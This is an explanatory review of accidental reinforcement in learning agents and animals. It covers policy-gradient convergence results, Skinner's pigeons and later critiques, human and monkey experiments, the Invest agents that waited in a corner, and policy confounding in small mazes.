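| Natural gradient, no baseline | Falls exponentially | May settle on a worse action |
| Normalised gradient, no baseline | Falls exponentially | May settle on a worse action |
| Natural gradient, baseline at the policy's average reward | Falls no faster than 1/t | Reaches the best action |
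| Natural gradient, baseline between the two highest rewards | Rises | Reaches the best action |
| Natural gradient, baseline above the highest reward | Rises | Never settles |

The guarantee for the average-reward baseline extends to tasks with many states, but the proof assumes that the agent knows the true average. Real agents have to estimate it from the same lucky or unlucky play that skews the policy.

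### Noisy rewards

Most of these proofs assume that an action gives the same reward every time, which rules out lucky rewards. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* proves convergence with noisy rewards, but only with step sizes calculated from the true average rewards, which a real agent doesn't have.

An agent that is guaranteed to escape its preference for a worse action can still take a very long time to do so. In one of that paper's simulations, the best of twenty actions gave an average reward of 0.97 and the second best gave 0.95. The best action's reward varied by about 3 points either way. The agent started with an 88% probability of choosing the second-best action and took about eight million updates to move away from it.

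The guarantees for the plain policy gradient have become stronger over time. Chung and colleagues proved that it converges on the better of two actions if the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) extended the result to small enough constant step sizes. *Small steps no more* (2025) showed that, with noisy rewards and any constant step size, the agent converges on the best action with probability 1, as long as no two actions have the same average reward.

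These theorems describe what happens if training never ends. Chung and colleagues found that agents using the plain gradient with a negative baseline could still be stuck near the worse action when a simulation ended. Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, identifies a case where the delay is extreme, in which two actions are nearly equally good and many others are much worse. The agent soon abandons the bad actions, but unless the step size is very small, it also "picks a winner" between the two good ones at random.

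The reason is that the plain update favours whichever good action is already ahead. On average, an action's score changes by

α · π(a) · (average reward of a − average reward of the policy)

Suppose the best action gives a reward of 1, the runner-up 0.99 and all the others 0. If early luck has left the best action with a probability of 10% and the runner-up with 20%, the policy's average reward is about 0.30. On average, the next update raises the best action's score by 0.070α and the runner-up's by 0.138α, so the runner-up's lead grows even though its reward is lower. By the time the probabilities of the bad actions have fallen close to zero, one of the two good actions has nearly all the probability.

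To avoid this, the step size must be no larger than the square of the difference between the two good actions, up to a constant factor. For a difference of 0.01, that means about 0.0001. With larger steps, the expected loss can grow in proportion to the number of rounds for a period that may be exponentially long in the number of actions. Lattimore proves this for a continuous-time approximation of the algorithm. He believes the approximation is accurate but does not prove it. His simulations of the ordinary algorithm show the same behaviour.

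### Worse actions and equally good ones

All of these results concern agents that lose reward by settling on a worse action. Many accidental habits, like the hopping in the timer game, don't reduce the agent's reward. The guarantees offer little help in those cases, because a guarantee that an agent reaches the best action doesn't determine which of two equally good actions it ends up with.

*Small steps no more* excludes ties and leaves them as an open problem. Lattimore (2026) allows ties in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* and proves that with a small enough step size, the expected loss grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. But his proof treats all the best actions as a single group and puts no limit on how unevenly the agent divides its choices among them.

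The update rule determines how a preference between equal actions develops. In the earlier example, where jumping and standing still both earn a reward of 1 and there is no baseline, the plain update favours neither action on average. But every round still moves the gap between the agent's preferences for the two actions, so the gap can't settle at any finite value. It must eventually swing far in both directions, so the preference keeps reversing, though the agent may spend a very long time doing almost nothing but jumping.

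The natural gradient without a baseline makes the preference permanent. If the step size is 0.5 and both actions start out equally likely, the agent has about a 48% chance of repeating its first action forever. Each time it switches, it may get stuck on whichever action it then favours, and eventually it does get stuck.

Setting the baseline to the policy's average reward does not remove the habit either. When two actions always give a reward of 1, this baseline again makes every update zero, so the agent keeps whatever preference it already has.

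The presence of worse actions can also strengthen a harmless preference. Suppose that stepping left or right ends the timer game with no points, while jumping and standing still both keep the character on the platform and earn 1. If by chance the agent now jumps with probability 20% and stands still with probability 10%, jumping's score rises by 0.14α on average and standing still's by only 0.07α, because the agent jumps twice as often and so reinforces jumping twice as much. Subtracting a baseline doesn't change these averages. The imbalance stops growing, on average, only once the agent no longer steps left or right, and by then it may strongly prefer jumping even though jumping earns no more than standing still.

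## Laboratory experiments with animals and people

Well before anyone studied accidental reinforcement in programs, psychologists argued that it occurred in animals. Their main evidence came from pigeons, but later experiments showed that much of the birds' behaviour had another cause.

### Skinner's pigeons

For *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), Skinner kept pigeons at 75% of their well-fed weight and put each one in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock swung a food hopper into reach for five seconds at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, whatever the bird was doing.

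Six of the eight birds formed habits so distinct that two observers could agree perfectly on how often each occurred. One bird turned counter-clockwise around the cage, and another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner. A third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung their heads and bodies from side to side, and the sixth made brushing movements towards the floor without touching it. The other two birds showed no clear habit.

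Skinner attributed the habits to accidental pairing, the same loop as in the jumping game. The bird tends to repeat whatever movement it was making when the hopper appeared, and if the next food comes soon enough, the bird will probably be making that movement again when it arrives.

The account also explains why short intervals between deliveries work better. Shortly after eating, most birds are still near the hopper and doing similar things, but after ten seconds their behaviour varies more. A short interval therefore makes two deliveries in a row more likely to follow the same movement. It also leaves the bird less time to repeat the movement without being fed. Skinner found 15 seconds very effective and one minute much less so, although he could lengthen the interval to two minutes once a habit had formed.

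Skinner measured how long a habit lasted without food in only one bird, which hopped from its right foot to its left. After the food stopped, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before the hopping almost ceased. When timed feeding started again, the hopping came back. Skinner then stopped the food a second time, and when he resumed it, the bird began walking around the cage instead. Such a change is expected if chance determines which movement is reinforced.

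The report gives little detail for such an influential result. Steele points out that it omits the number of sessions and how closely each movement preceded the food. Its only numerical record is of the hopping bird.

### Behaviour between feedings

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, recorded what pigeons did in each second between feedings. Four pigeons received free food, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds. Two others had to peck a key for food. An observer logged 16 kinds of behaviour by pressing buttons.

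Each bird settled into a fixed order of activities. Early in the interval, the birds performed what Staddon and Simmelhag call interim activities, such as turning, flapping or pecking the floor, which differed from bird to bird. Later, each bird began a terminal response, which it usually continued until the food arrived. All four birds given free food eventually pecked at the wall around the food opening as their terminal response. Birds that had to earn their food also showed both phases.

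Skinner's account does not fit either phase well. Food rarely came straight after an interim activity, so immediate pairing cannot explain why those activities became regular. A learner that also credits actions from several seconds earlier, as one with an eligibility trace does, could reinforce them slightly. Skinner did not report when in the interval most of his "superstitions" occurred, so some of them, such as turning, may have been interim activities.

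The terminal response is a bigger problem for Skinner's account. In the early sessions, three of the four birds usually had their heads in the food opening, including when food came. By Skinner's reasoning, this habit should have grown stronger, but pecking abruptly replaced it. Bird 49 switched between its seventh and eighth sessions and had not pecked in any earlier session, so there had been no pecking for food to reinforce by chance.

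Staddon and Simmelhag's main explanation was that pigeons peck at food and come to peck when they expect it, much as Pavlov's dogs salivated. They conceded that this did not cover every case. For example, it doesn't explain why the birds pecked the wall rather than the feeder.

### Feeding behaviour typical of the species

*The Basis of Superstitious Behavior* (Timberlake and Lucas, 1985) reports nine experiments, most of them with four birds that received free food every 15 seconds. In the first, all four birds behaved in nearly the same way. After eating, they often circled away from the hopper, then returned to its wall, where they stepped from side to side, bobbed their heads and bumped the wall with their breasts, but never pecked it. This wall-directed behaviour appeared within the first two sessions.

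Such similarity is hard to square with chance, which should give different birds different habits. Timberlake and Lucas then tested the role of reinforcement more directly:

| What the experimenters did | What accidental reinforcement predicts | What the birds did |
|---|---|---|
| Trained two birds to peck and two to turn, then gave free food | The trained movement has a head start and persists | The trained movement declined and wall-directed behaviour took over |
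| Stopped food for 12 sessions, then resumed it | Birds may pick up different habits | All four returned to wall-directed behaviour |
| Gave food for staying near the hopper | Wall-directed behaviour increases sharply | It showed no consistent increase |
| Withheld food if the bird was near the hopper | Wall-directed behaviour fails to develop | All four birds developed it; it later declined in three |

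Timberlake and Lucas concluded that regular feeding brings out movements that pigeons already use to get food. When they moved the hopper to the middle of the floor, two of four birds walked around it with their heads down, much as pigeons search the ground for seed. The wall-directed movements resemble the begging of young pigeons, but Timberlake and Lucas could not establish their function, so their link to feeding is less certain.

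Results from other species support the general idea. *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* (Ingvarsson and Fernandez, 2022) reports that ring-necked doves given free food behave much like pigeons, while chickens almost exclusively scratch and peck the floor, as their wild relatives do when foraging.

### The defence of accidental reinforcement

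One reply is that the later experiments did not really repeat Skinner's. Ono (1990), in *Superstitious behavior in humans and nonhumans*, objects that they concentrate on behaviour after it has settled, whereas Skinner may have watched his birds early in training. Staddon and Simmelhag's data partly support this, because behaviour in the first three sessions was much more varied and three of the four birds had no single terminal response. But if accidents had kept shaping the habits, the birds should have become less alike over time. Timberlake and Lucas had the impression that the birds became more alike, though they did not measure this precisely.

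The best evidence for Skinner's view comes from birds that first earned a few rewards. Neuringer (1970), in *Superstitious key pecking after three peck-produced reinforcements*, gave inexperienced pigeons grain for their first three pecks at a key. After that, grain came regardless of what they did, yet they kept pecking for about 50 sessions. Gleeson and colleagues replicated the result in 1989.

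Key pecking is an awkward test of accidental reinforcement, however, because a light that regularly comes on before food can make a pigeon peck the light, even when each peck cancels the food. Ingvarsson and Fernandez therefore argue that lights may have sustained the pecking in several of these experiments, including Neuringer's. They add that in many other studies birds pecked much less, often hardly at all, once food no longer depended on pecking.

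Another possibility is that inherited behaviour supplies the movement and accidental rewards then maintain it. Timberlake and Lucas could not rule this out. They found that earlier training affected which variants of wall-directed behaviour a bird used, so reinforcement probably shapes the details. But if accidental pairings were strong enough to maintain the behaviour, deliberate rewards should have increased it, and they mostly did not. The pigeon experiments are therefore weak evidence that chance rewards can create a new habit.

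### Experiments on people

For *Superstitious behavior in humans*, Ono (1987) put 20 students one at a time in a booth with three levers, a points counter and coloured lights. He did not tell them to do anything in particular. Points arrived at fixed or variable intervals averaging 30 or 60 seconds, regardless of what the students did. Three of the 20 developed persistent superstitions. One made a few short pulls on a lever and then a long one, another touched many of the objects in the booth, and the third responded differently to the coloured lights, which were unrelated to the points. Most of the students formed no lasting habit, so chance rewards can teach people superstitions but often do not.

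Superstition is easier to produce when a useless action comes just before a useful one. Catania and Cutts (1963), in *Experimental control of superstitious responding in humans*, gave people two buttons, only one of which earned rewards, at intervals averaging 30 seconds. Many people kept pressing the useless button because they often switched from it to the working one shortly before a reward. Catania and Cutts then imposed a delay between a press on the useless button and any reward for the working one, which reduced or eliminated the habit. The result matches the recency problem in temporal-difference learning, where a useless jump gets credit because it comes shortly before the reward.

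Other experiments ask people how much control they think they have. The true amount is the difference between two probabilities:

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

If a light comes on in 75% of trials whether or not someone presses a button, pressing has no effect on how often it comes on (ΔP = 0). In *Judgment of Contingency in Depressed and Nondepressed Students* (1979), Alloy and Abramson found that nondepressed students still overestimated their control when the light came on often.

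A simple count suggests why. Suppose someone presses the button in 32 of 40 trials and the light comes on in 75% of trials of both kinds:

| | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| Pressed | 24 | 8 |
| Did not press | 6 | 2 |

The light follows a press 24 times, so pressing seems to work to anyone who counts only successes. The eight trials without a press show that pressing makes no difference, but they are few and easy to overlook. If the light came on in 25% of trials, only eight presses would seem to work. Acting often and succeeding often together create an illusion of control, and someone who acts nearly every time sees little evidence against it.

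Rare failures can give people a false sense of control, just as frequent successes can. Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe an experiment by Aeschleman and colleagues in which people tried to stop the word "bad" from appearing on a screen, although nothing they did affected it. Participants reported significantly more control when the word appeared every six minutes than when it appeared every six seconds.

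People can detect real differences in their control over outcomes. *Is superstitious responding a matter of detectability?* (Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe, 2023) cites a study in which students who tapped a key gave ratings that roughly matched the probability that a tap produced the outcome.

Ingvarsson and Fernandez also warn that researchers cannot tell from ratings how a habit forms. A person may notice one coincidence, form a theory such as "two short pulls and a long one", and act on it. The habit would then come from a mistaken inference, and the reward need not have strengthened the action directly.

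### Monkeys that found an order in random rewards

*Superstitious learning of abstract order from random reinforcement* (Jin, Jensen and colleagues, 2022) compared three rhesus monkeys with a learning program. In each trial a monkey saw two pictures and touched one. Some pairs came from a set of five pictures with a hidden ranking, and touching the higher-ranked picture earned a reward. Other pairs came from a set with no ranking, and rewards for these were random. The researchers mixed the two kinds of trial and gave no signal to tell them apart.

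In some sessions the chance of a reward in the unranked set did not depend on the monkey's choice. It simply matched the monkey's recent success on the ranked set, which was about 75%. In other sessions, the experimenters made favouritism costly. A picture's chance of paying was

1 − 0.7ⁿ⁺¹

where n is the number of trials since the monkey last chose it. A picture the monkey had just chosen paid 30% of the time, while one it had passed over for four trials paid 83% of the time.

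The monkeys treated the unranked pictures as if they had an order. To measure how strong this order was, the researchers estimated each picture's position from the monkey's choices, sorted the positions and fitted a slope through them. Even random choices give some slope, because sorting always puts one picture first. The table shows the average size of the slope, and a larger number means a stronger order.

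| Rewards in the unranked set | Random choices | Monkeys | Q-learning program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of choice | 0.17 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Lower for recently chosen pictures | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.12 |

When choices did not affect reward, chance rewards led Q-learning to form an order of preference about as strong as the monkeys'. When favouring some options reduced reward, only the monkeys formed one. In two of the three monkeys, this order also carried over from training to new pairs.

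Jin, Jensen and colleagues conclude that simple reward learning cannot explain the monkeys' behaviour. They were about as likely to repeat a choice after a loss as after a win, which also suggests that the monkeys were not following the rewards closely. All three had practised with ranked pictures for between a month and several years, so they may have generalised and assumed that every set had a ranking. Another possible explanation is that they disliked uncertainty and kept to an order to avoid it.

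The comparison counts against this version of Q-learning, but a program that had also learned to expect rankings might do what the monkeys did. For at least two of the monkeys, the program also had little chance of forming an order under the costly schedule, because it chose almost at random. The researchers fitted its settings to each monkey's choices, including a "temperature" that controls how randomly it chooses, and the temperatures for these two monkeys were about 16 and 22. At 16, leaving aside any preference for the left or right side, the program chooses a picture it expects always to be rewarded over one it expects never to be rewarded only about 52% of the time.

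### When a false association is worth having

Animals may also keep false associations because missing a real one would cost more. Foster and Kokko (2009), in *The Evolution of Superstitious and Superstition-Like Behaviour*, argue that natural selection favours responding to a possible sign of something important when

p · b > c

Here p is the probability that the sign is genuine, b is the benefit of responding when it is, and c is the cost of responding. An animal can be wrong most of the time and still do better than one that ignores the sign.

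Suppose that one rustle in 50 in the grass comes from a predator. Running away uses 1 unit of energy, and escaping a real predator is worth 200 units. The expected benefit of running is then 0.02 × 200 = 4 units, which is more than the 1 unit it uses. The animal should therefore run at every rustle, even though 49 out of 50 escapes are unnecessary. It should stop only if fewer than one rustle in 200 came from a predator.

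The argument can also cover signs that are never genuine. Suppose rustling trees never hide a predator, but the animal can't tell their sound from that of rustling grass and hears both equally often. The chance that a rustle signals danger drops to 1%, so p · b is 2, which still exceeds the cost. The animal therefore does best to run when it hears trees rustle too.

Foster and Kokko's inequality describes which responses benefit an animal, and an inherited fear would satisfy it as well as a learned one. It does not imply that animals should generally assume they caused whatever just happened, and Gomes-Ng and colleagues found no such tendency in pigeons.

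In one experiment, six pigeons were each shown a lit key that went out either because the bird had pecked it or on its own. The bird then chose one of two other keys to report which had happened. The pigeons could tell the difference fairly well, but they did close to chance when the event was a food delivery instead. Their errors showed no general bias towards reporting that they had caused the event. In an earlier experiment by Killeen, pigeons leaned towards whichever answer earned the larger reward. That fits the inequality, but the bias came from rewards the birds had received during the experiment.

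### From animals to programs

The strongest objection to Skinner's account is that a pigeon may peck because it expects a meal, and pecking is its inherited way of looking for food. This objection does not apply to a game-playing program that starts with random actions, because the program has no inherited behaviour and its reward predictions affect its actions only through the learning rule. Accidental reinforcement could therefore explain habits in programs better than it explains those of the birds that inspired the idea. Bontrager and colleagues compared their game agent's waiting with the behaviour of Skinner's pigeons, and their case can be sound even if Skinner was wrong about the pigeons.

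A result in pigeons is also not evidence about programs, because habits can persist very differently in the two. After the food stopped, Skinner's bird hopped about 10,000 times before it eventually quit. A plain policy-gradient agent without a baseline would keep hopping, because a return of zero makes every update zero and leaves the policy unchanged. A Q-learning agent would lower its estimate for hopping after each unrewarded hop until some other action looked at least as good. The bird's 10,000 hops can't be used to predict how long either program would continue.

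Some programs do start with a repertoire. If a developer first trains an agent to copy human players, the agent may hop because the players hopped. Even an untrained network may choose some actions more often than others because of its starting weights.

The methods of the pigeon experiments apply to game-playing agents better than the findings do. Timberlake and Lucas doubted that chance reinforcement explained their birds' behaviour because different birds did the same thing. A developer can run a similar check by training many agents from different random seeds. If nearly all hop, the likely cause is something they share, such as the starting policy or a real effect of hopping on the score. If one hops, another spins and a third stands still, accidental reinforcement becomes more plausible. The developer can also give agents different habits before training and see whether those habits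 last, as Timberlake and Lucas did with pecking and turning.

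## A controlled experiment: the agent that waited in a corner

In October 2019, Bontrager and colleagues published an experiment in which five agents, trained from different random seeds, all learned to walk to a corner while waiting for a reward. The walk did nothing to bring the reward, and it made the agents late for the next one. Bontrager and colleagues explained the behaviour as a superstition like those of Skinner's pigeons.

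### The rules of Invest

The agents played Invest, one of a set of small arcade-style games from *Deceptive Games* (Anderson, Stephenson and colleagues, 2018). The rewards in these games are designed to lead a program away from the best way to play. In Invest, the character collects a few coins worth a point each and can then invest points by stepping onto one of three bankers. The banker takes the points immediately and pays back a larger sum after a delay, measured in ticks, the game's smallest unit of time.

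| Banker | Takes | Pays back | Delay in ticks | Profit per tick | Discounted profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 3 | 5 | 30 | 0.067 | +0.70 |
| Red | 7 | 15 | 60 | 0.133 | +1.21 |
| Blue | 5 | 10 | 90 | 0.056 | −0.95 |

The discounted figures use a common discount factor of 0.99 per tick. This makes the blue banker a bad deal, because 10 points received 90 ticks later are worth only about 4 now. The red banker is the best of the three with or without discounting.

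These are the rules of the 2019 version. In the 2018 version, the green banker paid back 8 points, and every payment came at a random moment. The fixed delays matter because they allow the same walk to end just before the same payment every time.

### What the five agents did

Bontrager and colleagues trained the agents with advantage actor-critic (A2C), a policy-gradient method that uses a learned estimate of each state's value as its baseline. Each agent trained for five million frames.

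The agents first learned not to invest, as the rules would lead one to expect. An untrained character bumps into bankers by accident and loses points immediately, while the payment comes at least 30 ticks later, after many unrelated moves. The agent therefore gets immediate evidence that bankers are bad but only weak evidence that they are good.

Later in training, all five agents started investing again and settled into the same cycle. The character invested with the green banker, ran to a far corner of the level, waited there for the points, and went back to invest again. The corner differed between runs.

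Accidental reinforcement can explain this cycle. Suppose the character steps onto the green banker and then happens to keep moving away. It will probably reach a wall and then a corner. Many of its moves have no effect there, so it is likely to still be in the corner when the 5 points arrive. The unexpected reward raises the estimated value of being in that corner, and over later rounds the higher estimate spreads back along the route until the first steps away from the banker look valuable too. Investing then seems worth losing 3 points because it comes at the start of a route that ends in a reward.

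The corner the agent comes to prefer depends on where its character was when the early rewards came, which varies from run to run. The preference then strengthens itself, as happened in the jumping game.

The early phase, when the agents avoided the bankers, was a different kind of failure. Anderson and colleagues call it a greed trap, in which a small immediate gain or loss steers a program away from a larger reward later. Two of their other games show it in a purer form. In Flower, a seed is worth nothing at first and grows to be worth 10 points, so a program that keeps picking it early gets little. In DeceptiCoins, the character chooses between two paths, and the one with coins nearby has the lower total. The small reward in both games depends on what the program does, whereas waiting in the corner in Invest earns nothing, because the banker pays on schedule wherever the character stands.

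### What the walk cost

An agent that waited beside the green banker could invest again as soon as the points arrived, so a cycle would take 30 ticks. An agent waiting in the corner has to walk back first. If the walk takes 12 ticks each way, the outward walk adds no time, because it happens during the delay, but the return walk lengthens the cycle to 42 ticks. Those 12 extra ticks could have earned the agent about 0.8 points. Each cycle still earns 2 points, so over 1,000 ticks the agent earns about 48 points from the green banker instead of 67, a loss of 29%. With a 20-tick walk each way, the loss would be 40%.

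The habit lowers the agent's return, but small changes to it recover very little of the loss. An agent that always stopped one tick short of its corner would have a cycle of 41 ticks. With a discount factor of 0.99, this would raise its discounted return at the start of a cycle from about 2.03 to 2.07. That difference is a weak signal next to single rewards of −3 and +5. Waiting beside the banker would raise the return to 2.68, but the agent would have to stay there for the whole delay many times to learn this.

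A2C scored 69.6 in Invest. Bontrager and colleagues compared it with six planning programs, which choose moves by simulating the game ahead. The best scored 190.12, and the other five scored less than A2C. A simulation shorter than 30 ticks includes the cost of investing but not the return, so low scores are not surprising. Anderson and colleagues had found a similar split with the 2018 rules. Of the 36 programs they tested, ten invested successfully without losing the game in all ten of their runs, and 18 never did.

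The corner habit explains only part of the gap between A2C and the best planner. Even if all 69.6 points came from the green banker and the walk took 12 ticks, removing the walk would raise the score only to about 97. Ignoring the other two bankers probably lost A2C more points, since using all three without a break yields nearly four times as many points as using green alone.

### Superstition or a clock?

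The rules of the game show that the walk did not cause the rewards, but not why the agents learned it. Bontrager and colleagues inferred the reason from videos of the trained agents, and they write that they "assume" it. They did not test this explanation by blocking the corner or varying the delay.

The walk may instead have served as a clock. A2C agents for arcade games commonly receive only the last few frames as input, so they can't count 30 ticks internally. But if an agent always follows the same route, the character's position indicates roughly how long ago it set off. The walk would then not be useless, because it would help the agent return at the right time even though it did nothing to produce the reward.

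Agents do sometimes keep time this way. In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2019), Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues trained agents to watch two flashes on a screen, wait for as long as the gap between them, and then look at a target. Agents with a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one step to the next, held their gaze almost still and tracked the time internally. Agents without one also learned the task, but were less accurate. Their gaze began to follow a fixed path at the first flash, switched to another path at the second, and reached the target at about the right time.

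The clock explanation also fits the use of different corners, because any route of suitable length would work. In the pigeon experiments, similar habits across birds were evidence against chance. Here, the differences between runs don't show which explanation is right, because both predict them.

Other details make a clock less likely. The agents waited once they reached the corner, and a character standing still gets no information about time from its position. Something else must have prompted it to leave, perhaps the arrival of the points, and an agent that can respond to such a prompt doesn't need to time the delay. If the banker disappears from the screen while it holds the points and comes back to pay them, an agent can also watch for its return instead of timing the delay.

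Learning to time by movement is also hard for an agent that learns from short stretches of play. Deverett and colleagues normally used stretches of 100 steps. When they cut these to 10, shorter than most of the intervals the agents had to reproduce, the agents without memory did much worse, but the recurrent agents did not. A2C usually learns from even shorter stretches, often five steps.

In *Chronocooked*, Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues (2026) ran a test that resembles Invest more closely. An agent in a small kitchen puts an onion in an oven, waits for a hidden timer of between 4 and 24 steps, and delivers the soup. Trying the oven too early has no penalty. Agents without memory mostly stood at the oven and tried it continually, however long the timer was, while recurrent agents with enough memory tended to wait before trying it. So an agent without memory doesn't necessarily develop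 a way to keep time when it doesn't need one. In a harder version, where taking the soup out too early or too late reduced the reward, agents without memory could learn to time a single interval, although only one run succeeded when the timing had to be exact. Whether the Invest agents had any use for keeping time therefore depends on whether they were penalised for returning early.

Waiting in a corner might also have helped the character avoid penalties. Because A2C samples its moves, a character that waits near the bankers will sometimes step onto the wrong one and lose 5 or 7 points. In a corner, the same stray moves are harmless. This would explain why all five agents went far away, even though they chose different corners, which chance alone explains less well. It is only a conjecture, but nothing in the videos rules it out.

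### Experiments that would decide

The obvious test is to put a timer on the screen. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) used this method to find out why a recurrent agent did better than agents without memory in a grid world. When the researchers erased the recurrent agent's memory at every step, it scored 67.0%. When they also told it the time, it scored 91.5%, which recovered most of the loss.

In Invest, a visible timer would give a clear answer only if the agent kept walking, because an agent that can see the time doesn't need to measure it by walking. If the agent stopped, either explanation could still be right. The timer might have replaced the walk as a clock, or, as in the jumping game, it might have prevented a superstition by letting the agent predict the payment. Giving the agent a recurrent network has the same drawback. Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent time-keeping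 mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent*, trained such an agent to mark every fourth frame of a video, and it kept time even when the video was blank. An agent like that wouldn't need to walk to keep time, but it could also learn to expect the payment.

Other changes to the game separate the explanations better:

| Change to the game | If the habit is a superstition | If the walk is a clock | If the corner is a safe place |
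|---|---|---|---|
| Lengthen the green delay from 30 to 60 ticks for a trained agent, with no further training | It waits in the corner until the points arrive | It goes back at the usual time, before the points arrive | It waits in the corner until the points arrive |
| Train new agents with only the green banker in the level | They still walk to corners | They still walk to some distant point | They wait closer to the banker |
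| Train new agents in a level where the investments run by themselves and the character can't reach the bankers | Some still form a habit, which differs between runs | They have nothing to time, so no regular route forms | They have nothing to avoid, so no preference for corners forms |

Lengthening the delay is the easiest of these because it needs no new training. It would show whether the agent was timing its return, but not how the habit began. The level with automatic investments tests accidental reinforcement more directly because it makes the walk useless but keeps the payments.

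A related experiment shows how to measure whether an agent uses its surroundings as memory. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) trained agents of different sizes to find a goal in a grid, with and without a visible path. A small agent with 16 adjustable weights per action and the shortest path in view earned more reward than one with 64 weights and no path. The Invest character leaves no trail, so its position would have to serve as the memory. Researchers could test this by making every part of the level look alike. If an agent that can't recognise its position still returns on time, it wasn't using the walk to time its return.

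Nobody appears to have repeated the Invest experiment or run these tests on it. *GVGAI-LLM* (2025) includes a variant called Investdie, but it evaluates language models as players, so it doesn't show whether an agent trained with A2C would form the habit again. The finding comes from five runs of one 2019 training setup in one small game. A recurrent agent, or the same agent after far more than five million frames, might learn to wait beside the banker.

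## Controlled experiments on correlations created by the policy or the training levels

The walk to the corner in Invest did not help earn the points. An agent can also go wrong when its actions do earn reward, if it chooses them using a cue that predicts reward only under training conditions. Researchers have found such cues in small mazes and well-known games, and have tested agents by breaking the link between cue and reward.

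### A maze where position replaces memory

Suau and colleagues built a small maze called the Frozen T-Maze. The agent starts at the left and sees a green or purple signal in the first cell only. A green goal and a purple goal are at the right-hand end. The goal that matches the signal gives +1 and the other gives −1. Each step gives a reward of −0.1, which favours the shortest route. The agent always sees its own location, and it can remember earlier observations.

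A trained agent settles on one path after a green signal and another after a purple one. As long as the two paths don't overlap, its location reveals which signal it received, so it can forget the colour and still reach the right goal every time. An agent that wandered would have to remember the signal all the way to the goals.

To test whether agents do this, Suau and colleagues trained them with PPO in the ordinary maze and tested them in a version with ice in the middle, which makes an agent slip between the upper and lower rows. An agent that remembered the signal could steer back to the correct goal. The trained agents could not do so reliably, and their average return over 10 runs fell well below their return without ice, even though the ice only pushed them into cells they could have entered during training.

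The researchers also measured how much the agents used the signal. They fed the policy network the same history twice, switching only the colour the second time, and compared the action probabilities. Before training, the colour made almost no difference. After 10,000 steps, the agent had learned to use the signal late in the maze, and the colour mattered a great deal in the top right-hand cell. Further training removed this ability. By 100,000 steps, the colour had no influence in that cell, though its influence in the first cell had grown.

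This loss is possible because a neural network can drop information it no longer needs. Once the agent keeps to its two paths, location and signal agree in every training example, so a network that uses only location does as well as one that uses both. A lookup table with a separate entry for every history would not have this problem, because it cannot merge them.

### The definition of policy confounding

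Suau and colleagues define the problem by comparing what the agent observes with what would happen under an intervention. Let Φ(s) be the part of the state s that the agent uses, which in the late maze is its location. A policy π confounds this description if, for some state and action a,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if the same kind of mismatch appears in the probabilities of what comes next.

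The left-hand side is the reward for action a when the agent reaches that location by following its own policy. On the right-hand side, the do-operator means an intervention, in which the researcher sets the location directly and considers every value the ignored information could take, including values that never occur there under the agent's policy.

An agent that follows the best policy reaches the green goal only after a green signal, so its reward there is always +1. If a researcher instead places the agent at the green goal, the signal may have been green, which gives a reward of +1, or purple, which gives −1. When both colours are equally likely, the average reward at the green goal drops from 1 to 0, and the agent's location no longer predicts the reward.

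Suau and colleagues prove that this happens whenever a policy lets the agent manage with less information than the task generally requires. The agent's predictions can therefore be correct for every state it visits in training, so the problem doesn't show up in its training score.

### Tests with two algorithms

The other two test environments vary the kind of information an agent can drop. Key2Door is a corridor with a key near the beginning and a door at the end. The agent can't see whether it has the key, but in training it always starts near the key, so being far along the corridor means it has already picked up the key. In the test it starts in the second-to-last cell without the key. In Diversion the agent sees its exact column and row. Its best route stays in the top row, so it can ignore the row number until a diversion sign forces it into the bottom row.

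Suau and colleagues compared PPO with a deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network instead of a table. PPO learns only from recent play by the current policy. DQN stores past experiences in a replay buffer and trains on samples from it, so its batches mix experiences from many earlier policies. All results are averages over 10 random seeds.

| Training method | Performance off the usual path |
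|---|---|
| PPO | Rises at first, then falls as the agent commits to one path |
| DQN with the last 100,000 experiences | Stays optimal |
| DQN with the last 10,000 experiences | Falls after the early exploration phase |
| DQN with the last 10,000 experiences and 10% random actions to the end | Holds up in Frozen T-Maze, improves in Diversion, not fixed in Key2Door |
| PPO with 20% of actions replaced by random ones | Holds up in Frozen T-Maze, improves in Diversion, not fixed in Key2Door |

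The exploration schedule explains why buffer size matters. The DQN agents began by acting entirely at random and reduced their random moves to zero over 20,000 steps. A buffer of 10,000 experiences has therefore lost every exploratory move by step 30,000, while a buffer of 100,000 still contains some at step 100,000. A large buffer would only postpone the problem, because it would also lose these moves if training continued long enough after exploration ended.

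Random actions work by sending the agent off its path during training, so that its location sometimes doesn't match the signal. In the T-Maze, a stray move between the rows can be enough. In Key2Door, the agent would have to make a long run of wrong moves to get almost to the door without the key. In a later version of the corridor, an agent that makes the best move 80% of the time has no key in only 0.3% of its visits to the relevant cell. More noise would produce more visits without the key, but too much changes which policy is best, and random moves may be unacceptable where mistakes are dangerous.

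### What the advantage function changes

PPO's poor results are surprising because PPO normally multiplies its updates by advantages, and in the bandit proofs a baseline stopped the natural gradient from committing too early. In *Breaking Habits*, Suau (2025) argues that advantages do protect against policy confounding, but that a common programming detail cancels the protection.

The advantage is the return of an action minus the policy's average return in the same situation. If the agent's value estimate depends on location alone, "the same situation" means the same location, with or without the key. Suau shows that the advantage can then be written as

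A(s, a) = (1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))) · (Q(s, a) − Q̃)

Here P(s, a | Φ(s)) is the fraction of all visits that look the same to the agent in which it is in state s and takes action a. Q(s, a) is the expected return for that pair, and Q̃ is the average expected return for all the other pairs that share the same appearance. The first factor approaches zero as a pair becomes routine, so the agent learns little from repeating what it nearly always does.

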